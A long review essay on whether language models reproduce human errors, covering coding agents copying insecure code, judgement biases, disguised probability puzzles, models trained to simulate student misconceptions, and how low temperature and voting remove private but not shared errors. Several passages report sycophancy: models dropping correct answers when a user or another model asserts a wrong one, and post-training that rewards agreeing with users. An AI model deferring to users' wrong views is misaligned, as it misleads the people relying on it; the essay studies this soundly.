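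On average, each model wrote 151 lines that were closer to the correction and 149 that were closer to the bug. These counts measure textual similarity, because the researchers couldn't run the unfinished programs. Exact matches are firmer evidence. GPT-4o exactly reproduced the corrected line in 151 cases and the buggy line in 152.

The three OpenAI models in the study were assistants and the four open-source ones were base models. When the assistants wrote a line that resembled the bug, it was an exact copy 59% of the time, compared with 21% for the base models. This difference may be due to model size rather than post-training, since the OpenAI models are probably much larger and large models memorise more of their training text.

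A good predictor would produce a roughly even split between bug and correction. The code before the faulty line is often the same in both versions, and both may be in the training text, so a model often has no way to tell which comes next. Guo and colleagues asked the models only to continue the code, without comments, so the models had no instruction to write correct code and no room to reason. They also asked models to pick the best of several completions. Of the picks that resembled either version, only 48.9% were closer to the correction, so these older models apparently had trouble recognising the bugs as well as avoiding them.

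A model can also copy a bug from its prompt, even when it could have found the right code. In an example from *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026), GPT-4o had to adapt code to a new program. The code contained a plus sign that looked right in its immediate surroundings but was wrong for the program as a whole, and GPT-4o gave the plus sign a probability of 100%. When the researchers replaced it with a blank or a more obviously wrong minus sign, GPT-4o chose the correct symbol.

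*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in coding agents, much newer systems that can explore a project's files, edit them and run programs. The researchers took real projects, removed the code at a place where a security flaw had once occurred, and asked agents to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check in one version and lacked it in the other.

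All five agents, including those running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code much less often when the similar code was insecure. The rate of secure code fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%.

The effect appeared even though these agents could reason before they wrote. Warning them about bugs in existing code or telling them to follow good security practice reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. But the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time when Sun and colleagues asked them to review the flawed code they had written, so most of these errors were not blind spots. The rest could be blind spots, or flaws that are hard for anyone to find.

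When asked for reasons, the agents answered in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere. This fits the experiment, though a model's account of its own behaviour may be only a plausible story. It also fits what pre-training rewards, because a programmer who has left out a safety check once is more likely to leave it out again, so a predictor given one careless function should predict another.

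The evidence on whether models copy flaws from the prompt is mixed. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI-written code, showed models examples of insecure functions and found that they did not copy the flaws. The functions were short, at most 2,000 characters. Copying may depend on how much the task relies on the surrounding code. When Sun and colleagues had agents write a new web application beside unrelated ones, results differed by only 7.8 points between secure and insecure surroundings.

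### Biases in judgement

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three assistants, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, by asking each question with and without something meant to trigger a bias. In judgement tasks such as anchoring, the trigger moved the average answer by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a scale of 100. The order of the options had a much larger effect. On opinion questions, the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% by chance.

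Prompts meant to counter the biases greatly reduced the preference for the first option, so that preference fails the first check. The prompts lowered accuracy on judgement tasks by 4.4 points, so the judgement biases are better candidates for blind spots, though the result doesn't show whether the models would notice the same bias in someone else's reasoning.

Huang and colleagues also found a direction in two models' activations that separated prompts encouraging a mental shortcut from prompts warning against it. Subtracting this direction reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. This suggests that some biases work like the switches in the subtraction example, which a network can set differently for different writers. However, adjusting Qwen's judgement biases also lowered its scores on other tests by up to 19 points.

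Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that models exaggerate human biases, and that many of these biases grow with each new generation of models. In one study they cite, models described African Americans positively when asked about them directly. But several models were more likely to give a speaker a low-status job or convict them of a crime when the same content appeared in African American English instead of Standard American English.

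Their explanation is that post-training teaches a model to state the unbiased answer but leaves in place the association that drives its decisions. The coding agents similarly wrote code with flaws that they could identify when asked. In people, this kind of prejudice is a typical blind spot, because those who have it sincerely deny it. Researchers could apply the third check to a model by showing it pairs of someone else's verdicts, in cases that differ only in the defendant's dialect, and asking whether anything is wrong.

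Their article is a commentary that collects evidence to support an argument, and its claim about growing bias doesn't hold for every kind of error. Models have improved on the best-known puzzles from psychology.

### Old puzzles in disguise

In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) repeated classic tests of human reasoning on recent commercial models and did not find the errors that earlier studies had reported. They then gave 16 model configurations from eight companies 50 standard probability exercises and 20 problems designed to mislead intuition. Average accuracy was 96% on the exercises and 59% on the misleading problems. Accuracy also dropped by more than 20% when they disguised famous paradoxes as new stories.

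One of their problems is a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which has a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't have it and offers a switch. Switching wins two times out of three, but most people think it makes no difference.

In the variant, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. The host opens one of the other doors at random from those with a sheep behind them, and reveals the ordinary sheep. The contestant's door hides one of three things:

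- If it hides the special sheep, the host has to reveal the ordinary one. This happens with probability 1/3.
- If it hides the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time, so the probability of this case is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.
- If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host can't reveal it.

The first case is twice as likely as the second, so the contestant wins two times out of three by keeping the original door. Several models wrongly answered that the contestant should switch.

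The models had learned the correct answer to the original puzzle from human text and applied it to a changed question. Someone who had read the solution might make the same mistake if they didn't notice the change, but the usual human mistake is to say that switching makes no difference.

Versions of the models that reasoned before answering made considerably fewer errors on the misleading problems, and the best of them, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 84%. The errors that remain pass the first two checks, because the task in an exercise is to give the correct answer.

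Part of the study comes close to the third check. Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to the prompt and presented it as the user's opinion. The wrong answer alone lowered accuracy by 11% relative to the original score. Adding an argument based on typical human fallacies lowered it by 7%. But when the argument came from another model that had got the problem wrong, accuracy fell by 34%, and reasoning gave no clear protection.

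The models resisted human fallacies much better than they resisted one another's mistakes, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they shared our blind spots. But this result has other possible explanations. The fallacies written by the researchers may have been less convincing, and a model can go along with a user's opinion without believing it.

The study had no human comparison group, and its models are no longer the latest. OpenAI, for example, has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Stronger models sometimes recognised the disguised puzzles, so the 20% drop is only a rough measure of how much they rely on familiar wording.

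### Where a human-like error comes from

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, trace human-like biases to the training text, the network's architecture and the people who rate its answers. Both sides of the debate about predictors and imitators focus mainly on the training text. If people's writing reflects anchoring, a network can lower its loss by learning to produce anchored estimates. A bias that comes from the training text should already exist in the base model and go in the same direction as in people.

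The architecture can produce a similar bias even when the training text contains none. Most language models use causal masking, which means that the network processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. It therefore processes the first option in a list without the second, but the second with the first, which can make the model sensitive to their order. People are also sensitive to order, so the bias may look human even though it comes from the architecture.

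Human raters can introduce bias during post-training. If 70% of raters wrongly think Reno is east of Los Angeles and nobody checks a map, they will prefer the answer "east", and training will make that answer more likely. Raters can also favor answers that agree with the user, which may be why wrong opinions in the prompt lowered accuracy in the probability study.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pre-training from those of later training. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's sets of example instructions and answers as well as their own, then measured 32 biases in the resulting models. Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared examples, which suggests that pre-training shaped the biases more than the examples did. The researchers found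 the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

The grouping was weak, however. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping the models by base model scored 0.10 and grouping them by examples scored 0.03. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It also didn't test the effect of human ratings, because the later training used example answers instead.

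The individual scores make it less likely that models simply copy human errors. Itzhak and colleagues measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. Positive scores mean a human-like bias and negative scores the reverse. For logically valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero. After their original instruction training, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32. What OLMo learned in pre-training didn't lead to the human error here. A model that hardly understands the task would also score near zero, so the base models' scores don't show that they reasoned well.

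Some biases have no obvious source in human text. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite a study by Jan Kulveit and others which found that language models prefer text written by language models. In another study, models developed biases towards invented social groups that were equally good at the task. To find out where such biases start, Marin-Llobet and colleagues want AI companies to give researchers copies of a model from each stage of its training. Researchers could then test the same network before and after human raters influenced it.

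## Can a model learn people's errors without catching them?

Trainee teachers need practice with pupils who get things wrong, and tutoring software companies want to test their products before children use them. Language models could play these pupils, so education researchers have been training and prompting models to make particular mistakes. These experiments are the most direct test so far of the two views of prediction, because the researchers choose which errors go into the training data and can check afterwards whether the model still solves the same problems correctly.

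### One equation, several wrong answers

Multiplying out the bracket in 7x = 3(x + 4) gives 7x = 3x + 12, so 4x = 12 and x = 3. A common mistake is to multiply only the first term in the bracket. A student who does this writes 7x = 3x + 4, then uses correct algebra to get 4x = 4 and x = 1.

Other students go wrong in other places, and each misconception gives its own answer.

| What the student does | Faulty step | Answer |
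|---|---|---|
| Multiplies only the first term | 3(x + 4) becomes 3x + 4 | 1 |
| Multiplies only the second term | 3(x + 4) becomes x + 12 | 2 |
| Adds instead of multiplying | 3(x + 4) becomes 3 + x + 4 | 7/6 |
| Forgets to divide at the end | 4x = 12 becomes x = 12 | 12 |
| Divides the wrong way round | 4x = 12 becomes x = 4/12 | 1/3 |

A system that can predict these errors without sharing them could produce any of the answers on request, and would still give x = 3 when asked for the solution. A system that had picked up the first error would give x = 1 whether it was asked for the mistaken answer or the solution.

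### Training on what students say

The first results suggested that models do pick up people's errors when they learn to predict them. In *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024) trained Vicuna, an open-source assistant, on 648 student-tutor conversations about college biology. One version learned to predict the student's turns, including the misconceptions. A control version learned to predict the tutor's turns instead. In another version, special markers showed where each student turn began and ended.

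The researchers then gave all the versions standard tests, none of which asked the model to play a student. These are the percentage scores for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Extra training | School science (ARC) | TruthfulQA | Exams in many subjects (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 50.3 | 51.0 |
| Tutor's turns | 52.1 | 52.3 | 51.3 |
| Student's turns | 40.6 | 36.9 | 50.8 |
| Student's turns with markers | 45.5 | 44.8 | 51.5 |

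The model's scores fell by about 13 points on each of the first two tests when it learned to predict the student, but hardly fell when it learned to predict the tutor. With the markers, the model regained more than half of the lost points on TruthfulQA and over a third on the science questions.

Sonkar and colleagues conclude that the training damaged the model's factual knowledge. The last column casts doubt on this, because a model that had lost its knowledge should also have done worse on exams in many subjects. More probably, the model kept most of its knowledge but learned to answer like a confused student even when nobody had asked it to. The partial recovery with markers fits this explanation, since the markers indicated when a student was speaking.

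### One misconception or ten

In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in algebra. They wrote software that generates equations of 16 types and solves them step by step, either correctly or with one of 20 misconceptions from earlier research on how people learn algebra. The error with 7x = 3(x + 4) is one of the 20.

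The researchers used three small assistants with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained each one on 2,000 correct solutions for every type of equation, until it could solve at least 90% of new equations, and introduced errors only after that.

In the first experiment, a model saw between 100 and 3,200 worked solutions that all contained the same misconception. As it got better at reproducing the error, it solved fewer equations correctly. Its accuracy fell even on types of equation where the misconception couldn't arise, so it had not learned which equations the error applies to.

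Adding correct solutions to the training data largely fixed the problem for most misconceptions. One correct solution for every four faulty ones could be enough. The models went back to solving the other equations correctly, and still reproduced the error 90% to 95% of the time where it applied.

In the second experiment, the models learned ten misconceptions at once, from 100 to 800 examples of each. They learned to reproduce the errors while their accuracy at solving equations correctly rose from 93% to 98%, even though the training data included no correct solutions. Learning the errors took a lot of data. With 80 examples of each misconception, the models could reproduce only one of the ten more than 90% of the time.

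Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing several kinds of error helps a model distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. They didn't test this, but log loss could explain such an effect. When every solution contains the same error, a model can predict them all by always making that error, so ignoring the instructions doesn't increase its loss. Suppose instead that ten errors are equally common and any of them could occur in the same equation. A model that ignores its instructions can't predict which error will appear, and loses at least ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, per solution on average. A model that uses the instructions avoids nearly all of this loss. Training therefore makes the error depend on the request, much like the switches in the subtraction example, and a request for a correct solution can leave all the switches off.

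This explanation assumes that the prompt specifies which error the model should make. The paper says that the ten-misconception model should solve problems correctly "when prompted to do so", but it doesn't print the prompts. They must indicate the error somehow, because nine of the ten misconceptions can occur in the same type of equation, and a model couldn't reproduce each of them more than 90% of the time without that information.

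If the prompt describes the misconception in words, the model may have learned to apply a faulty rule explained to it, but if the prompt contains only a code, it may have learned a separate habit for each of the ten misconceptions. Researchers could test whether the model can apply a newly explained rule by describing an eleventh misconception that was absent from the training data.

### The faulty steps have to be visible

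In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the models on final answers alone, such as x = 1 for 7x = 3(x + 4). The models then failed to learn the misconceptions, reproducing the errors less than 30% of the time even after 1,600 examples of a single misconception or 800 examples of each of the ten. For several misconceptions, the figure was below 1%.

The researchers attribute this to the fact that a bare answer doesn't show where the solution went wrong. A small model may also need to write out its working to solve such an equation at all, in which case training it to give bare answers would leave it unable to do so. Training the same models on bare correct answers would help distinguish these explanations.

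Either way, the successful models produced x = 1 by writing the step a student would write and then continuing correctly. This fits Kulveit's argument that running the faulty procedure is often the easiest way to predict its result. It also resembles Christiano's description of thinking "via" the prediction of human steps. But the models trained on ten misconceptions could still carry out the correct procedure, even though they had learned to reproduce errors in their written work.

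The result also counts against an earlier argument by Sonkar and colleagues that a single model couldn't represent students with contradictory misconceptions, so simulating a whole class would take many models. Their proof assumed that models struggle to hold inconsistent rules at the same time, but the ten-misconception models held several such rules along with the correct one.

### What this suggests about ordinary text

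Pre-training text comes from many authors who make different mistakes, and many others who get the same things right. So it resembles the training data with ten misconceptions, or the data with correct solutions mixed in, much more than the data with one misconception. Training on it should lead a model to learn errors as things that some writers do in some circumstances. This is the best experimental support so far for the outside view of corrected blind spots.

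A universal blind spot is more like the single misconception, because there are no correct examples to show where the error stops. But the single-misconception models had learned to solve the equations before they were trained on any mistakes, an advantage that a model exposed to a universal blind spot in pre-training doesn't have.

The comparison with pre-training is loose, however. The models were small, and their errors came from software that applied each misconception with perfect consistency. Real students often make an error on one problem and avoid it on the next. Web text also doesn't come with labels stating the writer's misconceptions, so a model has to infer them from other clues. If those clues are weak, ignoring them barely increases the model's prediction error, and the model could repeat errors in contexts where they don't belong.

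### Staying wrong when a teacher objects

Most simulated students are assistants asked to play a student, rather than models specially trained for it. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested whether seven models could stay in that role once a teacher responded.

Each model received a maths problem and a wrong answer, with instructions to respond as a student who believed the answer was right. For instance, a student might work out 182 − 125 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives 63 instead of 57. The model then received one of three kinds of feedback:

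- Targeted feedback addressed the actual misconception, here the failure to borrow.
- Misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception that a student might plausibly have.
- Generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong and asked the student to try again.

A student who really had the misconception should change their mind mainly after the targeted feedback. To measure this, Do and colleagues defined a *selective flip score*, which is the proportion of cases in which the model switches to the correct answer after targeted feedback, minus the average proportion for the other two kinds. A score of 1 means the model always switches after targeted feedback and never after the other kinds. A score of 0 means targeted feedback works no better than the other kinds do on average.

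On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B switched to the correct answer 96% of the time after targeted feedback, 94% after misaligned feedback and 93% after generic feedback. Its score was therefore

0.96 − (0.94 + 0.93)/2 ≈ 0.02.

Five of the seven models scored between 0.00 and 0.02 on both sets of problems with either of two prompts. The other two, both versions of Llama, scored between 0.08 and 0.14.

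The Llama models' higher scores don't necessarily mean they are better at role-play. Llama 3.1 8B found the right answer only 59% of the time after generic feedback on the arithmetic problems, so a more specific hint could still improve its accuracy. A model that corrects itself 95% of the time after both the misaligned and the generic feedback can't score above 0.05.

The stronger models were solving the problems again and presenting the results as responses to the teacher, as one exchange shows. The student had answered 13 to |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution because an absolute value can't be negative. In the misaligned feedback, the teacher warned against splitting up the expression inside the bars and didn't mention negative values. Qwen3-80B-Thinking, playing the student, replied that it had forgotten absolute values can't be negative, and concluded that there was no solution.

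Asking the models to explain their wrong answer before getting feedback didn't help. Several of the stronger ones gave an explanation that fitted the misconception well, then abandoned it as soon as the teacher objected. Similarly, the models fine-tuned to speak as Darwin usually gave up his false beliefs when challenged.

This is close to the opposite of catching people's errors, because the correct answer was available to the models throughout, and the role had little effect on how they handled the problem once someone questioned them. So an assistant playing a mistaken person doesn't generally seem to be using that person's reasoning.

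All seven models were post-trained, though, and post-training rewards correct answers. A base model continuing a lesson transcript might stay wrong for longer. The study by Do and colleagues also didn't compare the models with real students. Some children who hear that an answer is wrong will check their work and find the mistake, so a realistic score is probably well below 1. And the prompt gave the models only the wrong answer, so they had to work out the misconception behind it.

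Training improved the scores considerably in some cases. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on example responses in which the student changed its answer only in response to relevant feedback. Qwen3-4B gained 0.555 on the arithmetic problems, but Llama 3.1 8B gained only 0.09 on a set of multiple-choice questions with more finely divided misconceptions. A model could make these gains by learning to recognise relevant feedback while remaining able to give the right answer, like the actress in Yudkowsky's analogy.

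### Predicting which mistake someone will make

To imitate a particular person's errors without sharing them, a model also has to predict which mistakes that person will make. Several studies have tested this ability, and most of the results are unimpressive.

Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, used multiple-choice maths questions whose wrong options teachers had written to match particular misconceptions. They gave each model a description of a misconception and asked which option a student with that misconception would choose. For example, the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 27, the largest number minus the smallest. A student who thinks the range is the largest number would answer 17.

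| Model | Solves the question | Picks the student's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4% | 66.3% |

Random guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time. The better solvers were also better at simulating students, so the two abilities are related. But GPT-4.1 answered nearly every question correctly and still mispredicted a third of the students' answers, even when given a description of the misconception. Some of these misses may be due to ambiguity, because a short description can fit more than one wrong option. All three models are also well behind current ones.

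Teachers rarely get a description of a student's misconception, so they have to infer it from the student's mistakes. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) tests models on a version of this task. The model sees one worked mistake and has to predict the same student's answer to a problem phrased differently. The nine models tested were less accurate at this than at solving problems directly.

Both of those studies asked models to simulate a student. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) instead tested whether models' own preferences resemble those of students. They collected 3,202 multiple-choice questions in six subjects, each answered by at least 50 students, and compared the probability a model gave each wrong option with the share of students who chose it. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.37,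 where 1 would be a perfect match. It fell to between 0.13 and 0.18 when the researchers scored each option's text separately instead of having the model choose a letter.

When the models chose a wrong answer, it was the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The largest model made far fewer errors than the smallest (435 compared with 1,781), but its errors matched the students' most common wrong answer slightly more often (59% compared with 52%).

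The overlap could mean that models and students reason in similar ways, or that the question writers made one wrong option more tempting than the others to anyone who didn't know the answer. The correlation's weakness is easier to explain. Exam questions on the web often come with an answer key but rarely with a record of which options students chose, so training does little to teach a model how popular each wrong option is.

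### Headlines and chess moves

Predicting who will believe a false news story is a similar problem outside the classroom. *BeliefSim* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a study in which 409 people judged whether each of 100 headlines was true. The researchers told models a person's demographic group and the beliefs common in that group, then asked them to predict that person's judgments. Grok 4 Fast correctly judged whether the headlines were true 97.7% of the time, but correctly predicted people's judgments only 88.6% of the time.

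This looks like another case of a model that judges facts better than it predicts people's judgments, but the comparison is shaky. For five of the seven models, the reported score for judging the truth is identical, to two decimal places, to the score for predicting people's judgments without any information about those people. That many matches would be very unlikely if the scores measured different things. People also disagree about headlines in ways no predictor could fully anticipate.

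Borah and colleagues also checked whether models failed because they were too confident that a claim was false to simulate someone who believed it. On false headlines, a model's confidence was only weakly related to how well it matched people's judgments. Being able to find the right answer had made the maths models drop their assigned errors, but it doesn't seem to be the main difficulty here. Data about people helped most. After training on survey answers and on people's judgments of headlines, Qwen2.5-14B predicted 92.4% of the judgments in a later study with new participants, though the headlines in that study came from the same original pool.

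Chess shows most clearly that knowing the right answer is a different skill from predicting people who don't. Conventional chess engines are far stronger than any human and can identify nearly every human blunder, but they are poor at predicting what a person will play because people often miss the best move. Maia, a chess program released in 2020, learned from millions of online games to predict the moves of players at a chosen skill level, and it predicted them much better than the stronger engines did.

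The same researchers trained another network to predict from a position whether the player was about to blunder. Game records show which moves people played but not which were mistakes, so the researchers used a conventional chess engine to identify the blunders. A network trained this way can learn which positions people are likely to blunder in without being able to find the right move itself.

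## What each view implies for capability: which errors can be removed

Maia was trained on human games to play like the people in them. But a model that learns to predict human moves can play better than everyone it learned from. Whether it does depends on how its moves are sampled and on whether the players tend to make the same mistakes. The same is true of factual errors like the one about Reno.

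### Copying the average writer

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) defined this effect in *Transcendence*. They call anyone who produced the training data an "expert", regardless of skill, and score each answer with a reward, for example 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A model achieves *transcendence* if its average reward on a set of test questions is higher than the best single expert's.

They first prove that copying can't make a model more accurate than the best expert it learns from. Suppose all the experts answer the same questions and contribute equally to the training data. Log loss is lowest when the model's answer probabilities match the data, so an ideal model learns the average of the experts' probabilities. If three experts are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time at temperature 1. More data wouldn't help, because an average can't be higher than the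 largest number in it.

Lowering the sampling temperature can remove errors that differ from writer to writer. Suppose two writers are asked for the capital of Australia. One says Canberra 40% of the time and Sydney 60%, and the other says Canberra 40% of the time and Melbourne 60%. A model trained equally on both gives Canberra 40%, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 30%. Sampling at temperature 1 is right 40% of the time, no better than either writer. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely answer, is right every time, even though both writers are usually wrong.

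Zhang and colleagues prove that if always choosing the most probable answer (greedy decoding) would beat the best expert, all sufficiently low temperatures produce transcendence, and that otherwise none of them do. Their definition of temperature differs slightly from the usual one, but both approach greedy decoding as the temperature falls. Low temperature works like a majority vote among the people who wrote the data. It can even help when the data comes from a single expert who knows the right answers but sometimes answers at random.

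### Learning chess from weaker players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on human chess games from a ten-month pool of about a billion on the website Lichess. They trained each model only on games between players below a certain rating. The model received the moves as text, without a picture of the board or a list of the rules, and learned to predict what came next. The researchers then measured its strength in 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

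The model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached about 1500 at a temperature close to zero. At temperature 1, neither surpassed the players it learned from.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, Stockfish estimated that lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. A weak player can play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the model assigns each blunder only a small probability, and a low temperature nearly eliminates it.

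The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its training games were less diverse. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. They think random slips can explain the gap between a 1000-rated player and a 1500-rated player, but not the gap between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated player. If so, 1500-rated players are held back by something that most of them lack.

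This is plausible, but the measurement doesn't establish it, because moves can become less varied either when players make the same mistake or when they agree on the best move. The networks were also small, with 50 million parameters, and may have been unable to play much above 1500 from text alone. Training a larger network on the same games would help separate these explanations.

### Three ways to know more than any writer

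In *Transcendence*, every expert was equally likely to answer every question, but real writers choose their subjects, and a model can combine what they know. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish three ways a model can outperform its sources, which they call denoising, selection and generalization. They tested each by creating a large set of facts about fictional people and places and simulating experts who knew only some of the facts.

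*Denoising* is the majority-vote effect from the chess experiment. In an experiment with simulated experts, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a plausible false belief about each of the others, such as the wrong country. The false beliefs were chosen independently for each expert. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, but about 20% at temperature 1. Greedy decoding did better because, for a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the right answer while the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones.

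*Selection* depends on people writing more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 80% of the time and about cryptography 10% of the time, a cryptographer is the reverse, and people outside each field share one popular misconception about it. Each would score 45% on a test that covers both subjects equally.

If both people write equally about everything, the model gives the right answer a probability of 45% and the misconception 55%, so greedy decoding is always wrong. If instead each writes 90% of the text about their own subject, the right answer gets 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%. The model is then more accurate than either person even at temperature 1, and greedy decoding is always right. The proof about averages doesn't apply here because it assumed that everyone contributes equally to every question.

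In the simulations, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. The model reached nearly perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own areas. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about subjects they didn't know.

*Generalization* means answering a question that no single expert could. One expert might know who governs a fictional town, and another where that person was born. Neither can say where the town's governor was born, but a model trained on both might combine the facts. Abreu and colleagues found that a model with a billion parameters did so 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which words occur together. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it was right over 60% of the time.

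The experts in this last experiment made no errors, so the experiment shows only that models can combine true facts from different writers. A model would need that ability to avoid an error that every writer shares.

### Private errors and shared errors

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right answer to a question. The remaining 0.6 could be spread over ten wrong answers at 0.06 each, or it could all fall on a single wrong answer. At temperature 1, the model is right 40% of the time in both cases.

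A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With the errors spread out, the chance of a right answer becomes

0.4² / (0.4² + 10 × 0.06²) = 0.16 / 0.196 ≈ 82%.

With all the errors on one answer, it becomes

0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.16 / 0.52 ≈ 31%.

| Temperature | Right, if errors are spread over ten answers | Right, if errors fall on one answer |
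|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 98% | 21% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

Voting removes private errors but strengthens shared ones. An error is private if other people make different ones, even if one person makes it most of the time, as the writers who favoured Sydney and Melbourne each did.

People also use voting more directly, by having a model answer a question many times and taking the most common answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PaLM, an older Google model, scored 56.5% on a set of school maths problems with one attempt each and 74.4% with a vote over 40 attempts. But repeated attempts by one model tend to fail on the same questions. Under a formula in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), if the errors of different attempts have a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth only about 2.6 independent votes, and no number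 of attempts would be worth more than about 3.3.

Written reasoning can remove many of a model's errors, but it can also make the rest harder to correct by taking the majority answer from several attempts. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two models that can answer with or without reasoning, using the same weights. Reasoning reduced the share of problems that a model usually got wrong from 37% to 14% on average. But when a model did make errors, they were more likely to be identical. On one set of maths problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched rose from 38% to 51%.

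Asking several different models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Some of this agreement doesn't come from human misconceptions. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer and no human belief to copy, but some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with correlations up to 0.35. A shared error among models is therefore only weak evidence that people make it too.

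### Does training favour the truth when the votes are equal?

In the cases so far, whether a model gave the right answer depended on that answer's share of the training text. A model might also favour correct answers for other reasons, for instance because they fit together and are easier to learn. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the errors were random, and in others they all came from one false rule.

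With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solutions, compared with the 50% it would assign by matching the text. With the false rule, it assigned them 49%, so it did not favor the correct solutions. Larger models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, showed the same contrast. When the share of solutions following the false rule rose to just 60%, models ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72% of cases.

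The models somewhat favored the correct rule over one kind of false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Otherwise, the results fit Kulveit's argument well. A network can learn a consistent mistake about as easily as the correct procedure, because both are procedures. But these models' training data had no other text that depended on the true answer, such as a measurement or a receipt, and real training text has plenty. The study also measured only the models' outputs, so it can't show whether the networks represented one rule as correct.

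### What each view predicts for shared errors

Both views predict that a base model given only the question about Reno will usually write "east". They differ on what would change the answer.

If the network represents the error as a mistake people make, it also has the right answer. A prompt that looks like a geography page could bring that answer out, and so could post-training that rewards accuracy on other subjects, even with no examples about Reno. On this view, many shared errors should be easy to remove, because training only has to change which answer the model gives.

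If the network emulates the person who compares the two states, a general instruction to be accurate does not give it a better answer. It would have to learn to compare the cities. Post-training could teach this, but only with examples or rewards that expose the faulty step, and it should have little effect on errors with a different cause.

The two views differ less than they first appear to on blind spots that some people have corrected, because an emulator can also emulate accurate writers. A network that runs one procedure with switches can set them to answer as a geographer would. The TruthfulQA results suggest that this was often not enough for GPT-3, since a prompt that encouraged truthfulness mostly made it decline to answer. Newer models may have more right answers available.

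When all the writers share a blind spot, a larger emulator would reproduce their reasoning more faithfully, including the error. A larger network of the kind Yudkowsky describes might work out the truth, but only if doing so helped it predict something in the text. Neither view gives a reason to expect voting to help, because none of the writers has the right answer.

### Measurements in the text

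Text contains observations as well as opinions, and people can record an observation correctly while drawing the wrong conclusion from it. A gazetteer lists Reno at about 119.8° west and Los Angeles at about 118.2° west. A model has to learn these longitudes to predict such pages well, even if most people think Reno is east of Los Angeles.

Learning the longitudes doesn't automatically correct the popular answer. Log loss still rewards a probability of 0.7 for "east" after the question alone, and nothing in that question forces the model to connect it with the longitudes. But someone can ask first for the longitudes and then for the comparison. Abreu and colleagues' results suggest that this should help a good deal, since their model combined facts much more reliably when it wrote out the intermediate step.

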